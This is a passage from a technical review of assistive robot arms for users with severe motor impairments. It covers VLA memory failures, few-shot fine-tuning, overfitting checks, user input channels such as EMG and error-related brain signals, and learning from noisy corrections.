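A robot's camera can't show it that the user has stopped liking tomatoes. The user has to correct an outdated preference, and may have to repeat the correction, which is tiring for someone who types with a mouth joystick. One remedy is to let old evidence expire. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, predict which tasks a person wants help with by comparing what they do alone with what they ask the robot to do. They use only data from recent days, partly because a person's physical condition changes. This comparison would tell the robot little about the user in the invented case, who can't move either arm and so does no physical tasks alone. Expiry is also wrong for facts that stay true, such as an allergy. It would probably be more useful to date each note and let the user hear and delete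 it.

The robot can also apply one resident's preferences to another. CarryOn gives the planner everybody's files and instructs it to apply only those of the person asking. Code that loads only one person's file would be safer, but it has to know whom the request is for. Recognising the voice isn't enough, because a caregiver may be asking for lunch on the user's behalf. A mix-up produces a plan that would suit somebody else in the house, so the robot could name the person and the preference before it starts, such as "Lunch for Maria, no meat."

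A wrongly retrieved demonstration is harder to notice. In the simulated retrieval study, the system often fetched examples of putting a bowl on top of a cabinet when the task was to put it in the bottom drawer, and vice versa. The scenes look almost the same. The policy still succeeded in the runs shown, presumably because it also had the instruction. Retrieving examples from the wrong task is therefore only a weak sign that the policy will fail, and Liu, Köster and colleagues found that the retrieval method with the best relevance score had the lowest success rate of the three non-random methods. A large distance between the current image and the nearest stored one may also be a warning sign. RICL can't cope with big changes in the scene or the camera's position, so moving the camera may make the whole collection useless until somebody records it again.

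Finally, the memory may be right but the arm may lack the skill to do the task. In that case, it goes to the correct object and then wanders or fumbles the grasp every time. Sridhar and colleagues say that RICL doesn't usually teach tasks, such as a tennis forehand, that are far beyond what the original policy can do.

### Deciding between memory and new weights

These failures can look the same to the user, who doesn't get the drink in any of them. To tell them apart, an engineer can do by hand what a perfect memory would do, by marking the right object in every camera view, choosing the right skill and giving a plain instruction. The engineer then runs the task ten times with nobody within the robot's reach.

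- If the arm now nearly always succeeds, the policy is fine and the memory was at fault. Correct the note, take new photos, or fix the rule that chose the wrong entry.
- If it succeeds sometimes, retrieved demonstrations may help, provided that the developer has trained the policy to use them. If they don't help enough, the same recordings can serve for fine-tuning.
- If it never succeeds, the robot needs new weights or a skill that engineers write by hand.

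Ten trials are enough for a rough answer. A policy that works 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing all ten, but one that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance, so ten failures don't rule out occasional success.

How reliable the robot must be depends on the task. Fetching the wrong mug one time in ten is a nuisance, but the same failure rate when approaching the mouth would mean nine failures a day for the user in the invented case. No system that retrieves demonstrations has come close to even 90% success on unfamiliar movements. For feeding, it is better to use memory only to choose the food, the order and the moment, and to leave the approach to a skill that engineers have tested separately.

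## Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations from one home

Sometimes the arm goes to the right cupboard and grips the right handle but still can't open the door. If better settings and stored examples don't help, the next option is to fine-tune the policy on demonstrations from the home, which takes five steps.

1. Name the failing skill as narrowly as possible. If the arm always reaches the handle, the skill to teach is pulling the door free.
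2. Collect demonstrations. Somebody drives the arm through the task, often 10 to 20 times.
3. Choose which weights may change.
4. Train on the recordings.
5. Choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy saved at some point during training. The last one isn't always the best.

None of the fine-tuning studies below reports a disabled participant or a test in somebody's home.

### Who drives the arm when the user can't

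| Who demonstrates | Advantage | What the recordings may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | Knows the user's reach, spasms and habits | Help that the caregiver normally gives with the other hand, such as steadying the user's head |
| Technician | Drives the arm smoothly | How the user sits when tired; a technician who tries the movement on themselves may lean forward without noticing |
| Remote operator | Can record at many times of day | Contact forces, and anything outside the cameras' view, such as a leg starting to spasm |

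The policy copies whatever the recordings show, so the user should watch the demonstrations and say which to discard. A yes or no for each is enough. For movements near the face, the caregiver should probably advise while the technician drives the arm.

### What training changes

Training an adapter uses the same imitation loss as training the base policy, but adjusts only the thin matrices *B* and *A*:

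minimise over *A* and *B*: the average of ‖π_{θ, *BA*}(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖²

Many of the studies use π0.5, an openly available VLA from Physical Intelligence, which learns by flow matching. Training mixes the demonstrator's action chunk *a* with random noise *z* to get *x* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network *f* learns the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action, by minimising the average of

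‖*f*(*x*, *o*, *l*, *t*) − (*a* − *z*)‖²

In use, the policy follows the predicted direction in ten small steps.

One layer of π0.5's language model contains a 2,048 by 16,384 matrix, which has 33,554,432 weights. Fine-tuning with an adapter of width 16 leaves those weights fixed and trains 16 × (2,048 + 16,384) = 294,912 new ones. Training this few weights can still change the arm's movements a great deal.

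Which weights to train depends partly on how the developer made the base policy. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compared six VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. When only the part that generates actions was trained and the image and language part was frozen, π0.5's success on long tasks fell from 98% to 47%. Recent versions of GR00T, Nvidia's family of VLAs, changed by at most six points. Nvidia had also kept the image and language part largely frozen during pretraining, which may explain the smaller change.

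The choice of base policy also matters more when there are few demonstrations. On one group of ten tasks, five of the six models reached 97–99% with all 432 demonstrations. With 50, or about five per task, the same models ranged from 31% to 94%. An installer who compares base policies by their published scores could easily pick one that adapts badly.

### Methods for very few demonstrations

Syed, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *ExpReS-VLA*, add an adapter to OpenVLA and make more use of each attempt. The system stores up to 50 successes and 50 failures in compressed form. For each training example, it retrieves similar past attempts and adds up to three successes and two failures. The loss has two parts:

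total loss = imitation loss + 0.3 × failure loss

The simpler form of the failure loss is max(0, *d*₊ − *d*₋ + 0.5), where *d*₊ and *d*₋ are the distances, inside the network, from the current situation to a successful attempt and to a failed one. If *d*₊ is 1.0 and *d*₋ is 0.8, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the failure further away. With *d*₊ still at 1.0, the loss reaches zero when *d*₋ reaches 1.5. If the simpler form gives more than 1, the system switches to a form that compares several failures at once.

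The failure loss added little on the real arm. The robot completed 147 of 150 familiar trials with it and 143 without it. This is convenient for home use, since people are unlikely to want to collect failures on purpose.

According to the paper's abstract, adaptation took 31 seconds on one graphics card, using 12 demonstrations. Elsewhere the paper describes the 31 seconds as the time for collecting the demonstrations, which is hardly possible at under three seconds each. The figure is probably the training time, which excludes the time spent driving the arm and labelling each attempt by hand as a success or failure. The system also assumes that the policy plans a whole sequence of actions from the first image without using later ones, so it is unsuitable for approaching a face.

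*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents Robotic Steering, a method that selects which parts of the network to train. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, units that combine information from different parts of the input. π0.5's language model has 144 heads. For each head, the method takes a moment from one demonstration, finds the moments in the other demonstrations that produce the most similar activity in that head, and averages the actions taken at those moments. If the average is close to the action taken at the original moment, the head probably carries useful information about the task.

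The method keeps the best 20 heads and trains small adapters on them and on the layers that process their output. On one task, the success rate was 80% with adapters on those layers and 10% without them, so choosing good heads only partly explains the result.

If somebody has moved the camera, the arm may still be able to make the right movement, but the policy may locate objects incorrectly. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore adapt only how the policy processes images. Their simplest version rescales and shifts each of the 2,048 numbers that describe an image patch, which takes 4,096 trained weights. In simulation with moved cameras, this raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 87.2%. A fuller version, Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA), puts adapters inside the image encoder. The team also tested FLA on a real arm in five tasks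 and reports consistent success, but gives no success rates.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, fix a moved camera by subtraction. They fine-tune one copy of the policy on a demonstration from the old camera position and another on the same task from the new position. Subtracting one set of weights from the other removes most of what the copies learned about the task and leaves mainly the effect of the camera. Apart from a step that filters out noise, the new policy is

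θ_new = θ + 0.8 × (θ_new camera − θ_old camera)

This would suit a home well because a technician could record one easy task with nobody in the chair and improve the arm's other skills too.

| Method | Trained weights | Demonstrations | Test | Success | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpReS-VLA | 98.3 million | 12 | Real arm; mugs, bowls and cans; 150 trials | 98% | 84.7% |
| ExpReS-VLA | 98.3 million | Same 12 | Same tasks with new backgrounds or objects; 50 trials | 98% | 32% |
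| Robotic Steering | 74.6 million | 20 per task | Real arm; marker, button, cubes and cup; 200 trials | 68.5% | 61.5% |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 1 per task | Simulation; moved camera; 40 tasks | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Domain Arithmetic | All, in two copies | 1 from each camera position | Real arm; vegetables, cubes and stapler; 60 trials | 81.7% | 51.7% |

The Robotic Steering figures are for π0.5, averaged over five tasks that range from 27.5% for pushing a cup to 85% for pressing a button. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training a much larger adapter, with 1,781 million trained weights in the Robotic Steering row and 467 million in the FLA row. Training fewer weights doesn't save much time. Robotic Steering took 185 minutes, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because every training example still has to pass through the whole network.

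The averages also don't show how hard precise movements remain. Domain Arithmetic pressed the stapler in all 12 trials but stacked the cubes in only five, even though cube stacking was the task demonstrated to it.

### Eighty-seven checkpoints in Tartu

Results were much less encouraging in a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* (Skrodelis, 2026). Skrodelis fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up objects from a table and put them elsewhere with a UR5e, an industrial arm. The base policy didn't work on this arm at all, and Skrodelis trained 87 checkpoints, on sets of up to 50 demonstrations, to find one that worked.

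That policy averaged 80% task progress in familiar conditions. Across 17 changed conditions, it averaged 40% and never completed the task. It handled a different gripper but followed instructions poorly, and moving the wrist camera reduced its performance more than moving the shoulder camera. The best results came with as few as 10 demonstrations, so more data didn't solve these problems.

Several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

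Task progress includes partial completion of a task. An arm that picks up the cup and never puts it down makes progress, but a user who wants a drink would call that a failure. The thesis's 40% task progress therefore isn't comparable with the success rates in the table.

The base policies also differed in how much relevant training they already had. Mitra and colleagues copied the robot and camera arrangement of DROID, a large public dataset, and used versions of π0 and π0.5 adapted to it. In the moved-camera studies, the policy could already do the tasks from the old camera position. An assistive arm on a wheelchair in an ordinary kitchen is probably closer to the Tartu case, unless the manufacturer has already trained the policy on that arm.

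"One-shot" can also mean different things. Li and colleagues used one demonstration for each task, 40 in all. Kang and colleagues used five demonstrations to adapt the policy for all 40 tasks, and FLA reached 74.3% in their test instead of 90.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 31.5%, worse than the policy's 54.5% with no adaptation. For the 20-skill arm in the invented case, recording 20 demonstrations would be much more work than recording one.

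Finally, the thesis counts failed attempts, while the papers mostly describe the method that worked. A technician in a new home will also have failed attempts, and each one takes time on the arm.

Training error is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because a policy that has memorised the demonstrations also has a low error. Somebody has to try the checkpoints on the arm, and when there are many, the one that scores best may just have been lucky. If 87 checkpoints all succeed half the time and each gets ten trials, there is about a 61% chance that at least one succeeds in nine or ten of them. The best scorer therefore needs a fresh set of trials to get a reliable estimate of its success rate.

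The best checkpoint also depends on whether the robot will later learn by trial and error. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated tests with a robot hand, the checkpoint with the highest success was rarely the best starting point for such learning. Keeping some earlier checkpoints is worthwhile if the robot may learn this way.

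### How overfitting to one kitchen shows

A policy overfits when it learns details of the demonstrations that have nothing to do with the task. If the plate was in the same place in all 20 recordings, for example, "move to the plate" and "move 40 cm forward and 10 cm left" fit the data equally well. The policy may therefore learn the second rule, which fails when somebody moves the plate.

The usual sign is high success in the familiar arrangement and a sharp fall after a small change. In the ExpReS-VLA study, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 127 of 150 trials (85%), but in only 16 of 50 (32%) when the background or the objects changed. With Robotic Steering, success at placing a marker in a mug fell from 72.5% to 37.5% when the marker had a different shape, and to 40% when there were other objects on the table. With the larger adapter, success on the same task fell from 62.5% to 25% when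 the lighting changed.

Some overfitting is acceptable, because the arm only has to work in one home. Syed and colleagues argue that a deployed robot needs to be very good with the objects around it, not with everything in its training data. That is reasonable for objects, but a home also changes from hour to hour, which is why the man in Nanavati and colleagues' home test rechecked his settings at every meal. ExpReS-VLA assumes a fixed camera, layout and lighting, so its 98% doesn't show that it would handle the changes in his home during a day.

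The simplest precaution is to vary the demonstrations. Ten recordings with the plate in five places, some by daylight and some by lamplight, are probably more useful than 20 identical ones. Changing the network can also help. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) removes layers whose output is nearly the same as the previous layer's, then fine-tunes. With a tenth of the LIBERO data, this raised the success rate from 77.7% to 84.6%, perhaps because a smaller network can memorise less. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) instead averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which improves success on unfamiliar variations of the new task and limits forgetting.

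### A check to run at home

Skrodelis followed an existing test scheme for robot policies and changed one thing at a time, so that a failure could be traced to its cause. A caregiver or technician could run a smaller version of this test in an afternoon, with the user giving commands from outside the arm's reach. For a skill that ends at the face, a dummy head would have to take the user's place.

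1. Run the skill ten times in the usual arrangement and count only complete successes.
2. Move the plate or cup about 10 cm and run it ten more times.
3. Put everything back, then change only the light, for instance by closing the curtains and switching on a lamp.
4. Put everything back again, then turn the camera slightly. If the camera is on the wheelchair, tilt the chair instead.
5. Swap the tablecloth or the plate for another one the household uses.
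6. Take the object away and give the command once or twice. An arm that still reaches for the empty spot and closes its gripper has probably memorised the place.

A fall from nine successes to four is a strong sign of overfitting, but a fall to seven could easily be chance, so more trials are needed. It also helps to repeat the failed conditions with the base policy. If the base policy fails in the same way, the weakness was there before the fine-tuning.

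If the failure came from a change in the plate's position or the light, the remedy is to record a few more demonstrations under those conditions and train again from the base policy. If the camera moved, a mark on its bracket showing where it belongs may be enough, and takes much less work than more training.

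## What a user with limited movement can signal to the robot

If a caregiver or technician records the demonstrations, the user mainly contributes corrections, meaning any signal that the robot did something wrong or should do it differently. A correction can be a whole sentence or one press of a switch, and the robot can learn much more from some corrections than from others.

### Seven channels

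The delays below for muscle and brain signals come from studies described later in this section. The other delays are rough estimates for an alert user.

| Channel | What one signal carries | Delay | Typical errors | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Direction and strength on two or three axes | Under 0.5 s | Overshoot, tremor, a pull towards the easier side | A shift and a turn in several directions at once |
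| Sip-and-puff | One axis, sometimes with strength | About 0.5 s | A cough or a deep breath | Anything while the mouth is full |
| Head switches, head or nose tracking | One direction, or a point on a screen | Under 0.5 s | Looking around, spasm | A correction while the head keeps still for a bite |
| Muscle signals | One of a few practised gestures | 0.24–0.44 s plus reaction time | Misread gestures, a sensor that slips | A gesture the system hasn't learned |
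| Speech | Goals, reasons, comparisons | 1 s or more | Misheard words, other people talking | Exact distances and split-second timing |
| Yes/no switch | One of two answers | Under 0.5 s | Late or accidental presses | What was wrong, or what to do instead |
| Brain response to a mistake | The probability that the user noticed an error | About 0.8 s after a hand would have reacted | Misses and false alarms | Which error it was, or how to fix it |

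Several of these channels are hard to use while eating. A user can't puff or speak clearly with a full mouth, and turning the head to steer the robot also moves the mouth that the fork has to reach. A feeding robot therefore needs at least one channel that the user can still operate during a bite, such as a switch at the shoulder.

A standard formula estimates how much information a channel carries. If there are *N* possible commands and the system reads a proportion *P* of them correctly, each command carries

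log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)) bits,

assuming that the user needs all commands equally often and that errors are spread evenly. A perfect yes/no switch carries one bit. A yes/no signal that the system reads correctly 70% of the time carries only 0.12 bits, so it takes about eight of them to match one reliable press.

### Why a joystick can't demonstrate a whole movement

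With a two-axis joystick, the user controls only part of the gripper's movement in each mode. In mode *k*, the stick's two numbers, *u*, produce the movement

*v* = *M*ₖ*u*

Here *v* is the six numbers that describe the gripper's shift and turn, and *M*ₖ is a six-by-two matrix. However the user moves the stick, *v* can only combine the two kinds of movement that the mode allows.

When the arm tips a cup at the user's lips, the rim has to stay in place while the cup turns. The gripper must therefore turn, rise and move sideways at the same time, which takes three control values. A two-axis joystick sends only two at once, so the user has to turn the cup first and correct its position afterwards. If the rim is 8 cm from the point the gripper turns about, a 30° turn moves the rim by 2 × 8 × sin 15°, or about 4 cm, before the user can bring it back.

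Switching modes lets the user move the arm to any final position, but the recording is a poor demonstration. It contains detours and mid-task pauses, and a policy that imitates it may learn to stall where the arm paused.

A seven-joint arm can hold the gripper in one position with its elbow in many different places, so even a perfect six-number command doesn't specify that the elbow should stay away from the user's shoulder.

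Engineers can partly work around this by adding a mode in which one input axis tips the cup around its rim. The user then chooses how far to tip it, but the engineers have defined the movement. It is usually better to let the user show where the gripper should end up and have a planner choose the path.

### What disabled users' signals look like

*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. Each participant did two everyday tasks, such as scooping cereal or unscrewing a jar, with a three-axis joystick, a sip-and-puff switch and a set of head switches. The sip-and-puff and head switches control one dimension at a time, so the user needs six modes to position and orient the gripper. One injured participant couldn't use the joystick, and another, who wore a neck brace, couldn't use the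 head switches.

Injured and uninjured participants differed in how difficult they found the joystick, how often they sent commands with it, and how smoothly the arm moved. They didn't clearly differ in how often they switched modes or how smooth their commands were. In both groups, people sent commands more often and moved the arm less smoothly on tasks they found hard, so a robot could use these signs to decide when to offer help. These links were weaker in the injured group, though. For arm smoothness, the correlation was −0.47, compared with −0.65 in the uninjured group. A threshold that engineers set with able-bodied testers may therefore be inaccurate for detecting when a disabled user is struggling. The injured participants were also much older on average (45 against 27) and nearly all men, so injury may not explain all the differences.

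Muscle signals can let people control a robot when they can't work a joystick. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with a C5 spinal cord injury and clinically complete loss of movement and feeling. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to bend or turn a wrist, the electrodes picked up the remaining muscle activity, and a small neural network identified the gesture he was attempting. He used these gestures to control a wheeled robot with an arm, for tasks that included drinking, wiping his face and fetching an energy drink from the kitchen.

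The researchers spent the first five days fitting the system to him. The network could tell five gestures apart, including rest, with about 91% accuracy on his left arm but only 77% on his right. The researchers cut the right arm to three gestures, and accuracy there rose to 98%. Even with fewer gestures, the right arm then conveyed more information per command, up from 1.07 bits to 1.42 by the formula above.

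To avoid acting on a single misreading, the system waits until at least six of 11 successive readings agree, which takes 0.24 to 0.44 seconds. In a test with prompted gestures, this rule and some smoothing cut false commands from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right. The delay is acceptable when the robot is fetching a can, but less so when it is moving a fork and the user wants it to stop.

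The signals changed as the sleeve slipped and its contact with the skin shifted, so the researchers retrained the network about twice a day. On the fourth day, the man said he hadn't slept, and he appeared to miss several of the prompts for gestures while the system was collecting training data. The system labels each recording with the prompted gesture, so if he missed a prompt for "wrist back", the network may have been trained on a recording of his resting arm labelled "wrist back".

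Still, the time he took to fetch a cup and drink fell by about 33 seconds a day over the last seven days. During the study, a steering error brought the arm into contact with his torso but didn't injure him. The robot's stop button is on its head, where he couldn't press it, so a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if needed.

### When part of the movement is the robot's

Shared autonomy makes up for a weak signal, but it also makes the recordings harder to learn from. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine the user's command with the output of a frozen VLA:

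executed movement = α × policy's movement + (1 − α) × user's movement

Suppose α is 0.5, the policy commands a movement of 4 cm to the left, and the user commands 2 cm to the right. The gripper moves 1 cm to the left. If the system stores that movement as the user's demonstration, the policy learns to go left, even though the user was trying to go right.

Storing the user's command, the policy's output and α separately shows how much the user and the policy each contributed to the arm's motion. It doesn't fully reveal what the user wanted, because people also give commands to counteract what the robot is doing. A user who steered the gripper back might have left it where it was if the policy hadn't been pulling it away.

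Zhou and colleagues tested three ways of setting α while the user is steering:

- Takeover sets α to 0, so the recorded movement is the user's own.
- Equal blending sets it to 0.5.
- The third method sets it by how well the two directions agree. It gives the policy 99.8% of the control when they match, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposite.

With the third method, the recordings in which user and robot agree contain almost none of the user's own movement. All three methods give full control to the policy whenever the user gives no input. A stretch without input could mean that the user was satisfied or too tired to intervene.

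A 40-year-old man with a C5 injury tested the system at home, using his remaining shoulder movement to work large joysticks and buttons. On a real arm, he finished tasks 15.5% faster with shared autonomy than with direct control and succeeded equally often. But he preferred direct control and rated its workload lower, at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 37 to 44 for the three shared-autonomy methods.

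By contrast, none of the thirteen able-bodied people who used the real arm ranked direct control first, and their success rate rose from 34.5% with direct control to between 64% and 77% with shared autonomy. The man with quadriplegia was already an expert at steering robots, so he had less to gain. He also had no practice with the shared methods and didn't know which one was active. A longer trial might have changed his mind. The same laboratory ran the muscle-signal study, and the man in that study closely matches him in age and injury, so the two results may come from one person.

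### Brain responses to a mistake

People who can't reliably move anything may still notice that the robot is doing something wrong. When a person sees a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes the typical pattern as a dip about 0.08 seconds after an error, followed by a larger rise between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds.

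A robot can use this response as a reward, or score, in trial-and-error learning:

1. The user wears an electrode cap and watches the robot.
2. A computer filters the recording and cuts it into short windows.
3. A decoder, usually a small neural network, estimates the probability *p* that a window contains an error response.
4. The system turns *p* into a reward, for example 0.5 − *p*, which is negative when an error is likely.
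5. It multiplies this by a weight *w* and adds it to the ordinary reward for finishing the task.

Two 2025 studies tested brain signals as feedback for simulated robot arms. Both replayed recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, so nobody watched the simulated arms themselves. Neither paper mentions any impairment among the 12 people.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), a simulated Kinova arm had to move a can past four obstacles. The decoder of implicit feedback was right 70–90% of the time for most people. By the end of training with this feedback, the arm succeeded in 39% of trials. It succeeded in 54% when trained with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand, and never when trained with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions.

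The second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used a seven-joint arm in a similar task. Success rose from 22% without the brain signal to 37% with the signal weighted at *w* = 0.3, but fell to 14% at *w* = 0.5. The arm collided least at *w* = 0.5, so it had probably become too cautious to finish the task. In the Kinova study, the highest weight tried, 0.7, gave the best result, but that study's reward was 1 − *p*, so the weights aren't directly comparable. An installer would have to find a suitable weight for each set-up.

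Some evidence comes from disabled people, but in easier tests. In *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities*, Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2022) recorded brain responses from ten people with cerebral palsy, eight with an amputation and 25 who had had a stroke. In a hospital, the participants attempted movements and then saw a tick or a cross, which they believed came from a decoder. Usama and colleagues could distinguish the responses to ticks and crosses with 84–87% accuracy, but they analysed the recordings afterwards and discarded the noisiest ones. They also warn that this kind of decoder had transferred poorly between days and between people.

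*Feel Your Reach* describes a live test in which eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without steered a robot arm. The injured group's error responses were weaker on average and varied more between people. Detection was still better than chance for participants in either group who had a clear response.

Even good error detection produces many false alarms when most movements are fine. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, tested 15 people who steered a robot arm with their right hand. The system detected 70% of errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of the other trials. If nine of the 90 daily approaches in the invented case bothered the user, a robot with those rates would detect about six of them and raise about 11 false alarms. That may be acceptable for a reward that the system averages over weeks, but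 not for a stop signal.

The response also depends on the user's attention. All 13 studies in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues took place in laboratories, and some found that boredom or a heavy mental load weakens the response. A user who is talking to a friend while being fed the sixtieth bite of the day may barely react to a clumsy approach by the robot.

Using brain signals to command the arm directly is harder still. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, a decoder did no better than chance during calibration at detecting whether the one participant with a spinal cord injury intended to move. Implanted electrodes give much better signals, but Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) note in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* that even the best decoders fall short of able-bodied performance at tasks such as moving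 a cursor.

### Four ways a signal can be wrong

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe body signals as noisy and highly variable, both between users and within one user. For learning, it matters which kind of fault is behind the variation. A simple model of a recorded correction is

*y* = *u* + *b* + *ε*

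where *u* is what the user meant, *b* is a bias that stays the same, and *ε* is random error.

Repeating a signal reduces the effect of random error, such as tremor. The average of 100 corrections has a tenth of the random error of a single one. If a yes/no signal is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine signals is right 90% of the time.

Collecting more corrections doesn't reduce bias. If a user's shoulder moves more easily to the right, their "straight ahead" may come out 10° to the right every time. After a hundred corrections, the robot would have high confidence in the wrong direction. Misread commands can also cause bias. In the muscle-signal study, the network recognised some gestures less well than others, so a robot that learned from the recordings would get too few examples of the commands assigned to those gestures.

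Missing signals are dangerous if the robot treats silence as approval. Suppose nine of the robot's approaches each day are uncomfortable, and the user reports eight when rested but only three when exhausted. The robot would seem to have improved greatly on the days the user was exhausted, although its behaviour hadn't changed.

Fatigue makes the other faults vary over time. Corrections at dinner may be more delayed, shakier and fewer than at breakfast, so a policy that learns equally from both can get worse from the dinner corrections. Rest usually reverses the effects of fatigue, unlike the lasting changes that a progressive disease causes.

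A short check can help separate random error, bias, missing signals and fatigue. Yang and colleagues' interface has a neutral mode that displays detected gestures without moving the robot. In a mode like this, an installer could ask for ten signals in each direction, once in the morning and once in the evening. Scattered signals suggest random error, a consistent shift suggests bias, and blanks are missing signals. If the evening results are clearly worse, fatigue is the likely cause. Learning methods that discount unreliable input need this information, because a method designed for tremor won't remove a bias.

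### What only the user can judge

A robot should not pay less attention to a user because their signals are poor. Someone with a shaky hand may still be a good judge of whether the fork feels too close or the next bite comes too soon. For the man who preferred direct control, the 15.5% time saving is about nine seconds on a one-minute task, and it's up to him whether that is worth giving up some control.

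In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), the robot handles obstacle avoidance, and the user's error responses teach it how much clearance that person likes. In tests with 13 able-bodied people and a real arm, it learned a preference from fewer than five demonstrations, although the decoder for those responses was only 70% accurate while the arm was moving. Calibrating the decoder beforehand took about 400 robot movements per person, which would be a lot for someone who tires easily. The decoder recognised an error 0.76 seconds after participants had let go of a joystick, so releasing a joystick or pressing a switch is a better way to stop the arm for anyone who can do either.

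Users can judge their own comfort, but they can't report what they don't feel. The man in the muscle-signal study may not have felt the arm touch his torso. Limits on force therefore can't depend on the user's complaints.

The robot can learn preferences by asking questions that the user can answer with the signals available to them. To choose among 32 approach distances, it could show the middle one and ask "closer?", then halve the remaining range after each answer. Five answers are enough if they are all correct. With a switch that is right 90% of the time, all five are correct in only 59% of cases, but asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 87%. The user then has to press or not press 15 times, which is still far easier than steering the arm through the movement.

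## Learning from corrections without learning the user's slips

Suppose the arm is bringing a fork to the user's mouth when the user nudges the joystick and the fork moves 2 cm to the left. The nudge may mean that the fork should always come in further to the left. It may also have been a spasm, or the user may have been steering around a glass that won't be there tomorrow. The user will have to repeat the same correction at every meal unless the robot learns from nudges, but a robot that learns from all of them will pick up the spasms too.

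A system can turn a correction into a lasting change in two main ways. In interactive imitation, it adds the corrected action to the training set and retrains the policy. Alternatively, it can infer from the correction what the person wants and choose later movements accordingly.

### Adding the corrected action to the training set

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the best-known form of interactive imitation. DAgger addresses how a policy's errors can build up.

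1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat, then keep the version that does best in a separate test.

DAgger can greatly reduce the effect of a policy's mistakes. If a policy errs in a proportion ε of steps while it is on the expert's path, the extra penalty over *T* steps can reach *T*²ε, because one mistake leads to others. DAgger trains the policy to have the same error rate on its own path. If it does, the limit is *uT*ε, where *u* is the largest penalty one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and *u* = 1, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. *u* is small when a mistake is easy to correct, such as a fork 1 cm off course,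 but the advantage can disappear when mistakes are hard to undo, such as spilling soup in the user's lap.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition, where an expert or a set of correct answers could supply the right action for any situation. A user with a two-axis joystick can't supply all seven numbers of an arm movement, so a caregiver or technician would have to do most of step 3, while the user marked the moments that need it. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) proposes dividing the work differently. A caregiver moves the arm from the laundry basket to the washing machine twice, and the user later adjusts the movement with the wheelchair joystick, for instance to lift long garments higher. Each joystick direction must always have the same effect, so that the user doesn't have to guess.

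Interactive imitation offers little protection against slips. Training pulls the policy towards every recorded action, including any caused by a tremor. Random slips average out only if the user has corrected nearly the same situation many times, which is unlikely in the first weeks. The user should at least have a quick way to discard the last correction.

### Inferring what the person wants

The second approach describes each possible path by a few features, such as its height above the table or the tilt of the cup. The symbol θ, which stood for the policy's weights in earlier formulas, here lists how costly the person finds each feature. A noisy-rational model then links corrections to preferences:

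P(correction | θ) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the correction under θ)

The person usually makes corrections that fit their preferences, but sometimes slips. The number β is their assumed reliability. At β = 0 their corrections are random, and the higher β is, the more closely the corrections follow their preferences.

The user may want the fork to come in further to the left, or may think its path is fine. If the reward for a nudge to the left is 1 higher under the first preference than under the second, and everything else in the comparison is equal, the nudge multiplies the odds in favour of "further left" by e^β.

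| Assumed β | Odds for "further left" after one nudge | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |

Suppose the nudge was a tremor and the user was happy with the path. At β = 5, the robot assigns a 99.3% probability to a preference the user doesn't have, and it delivers the next bite too far to the left. At β = 0.5, the nudge is only weak evidence for changing the path, so the robot can wait for more. But it then takes ten consistent nudges to reach odds of 148 to 1, which is a lot to ask of someone who tires easily.

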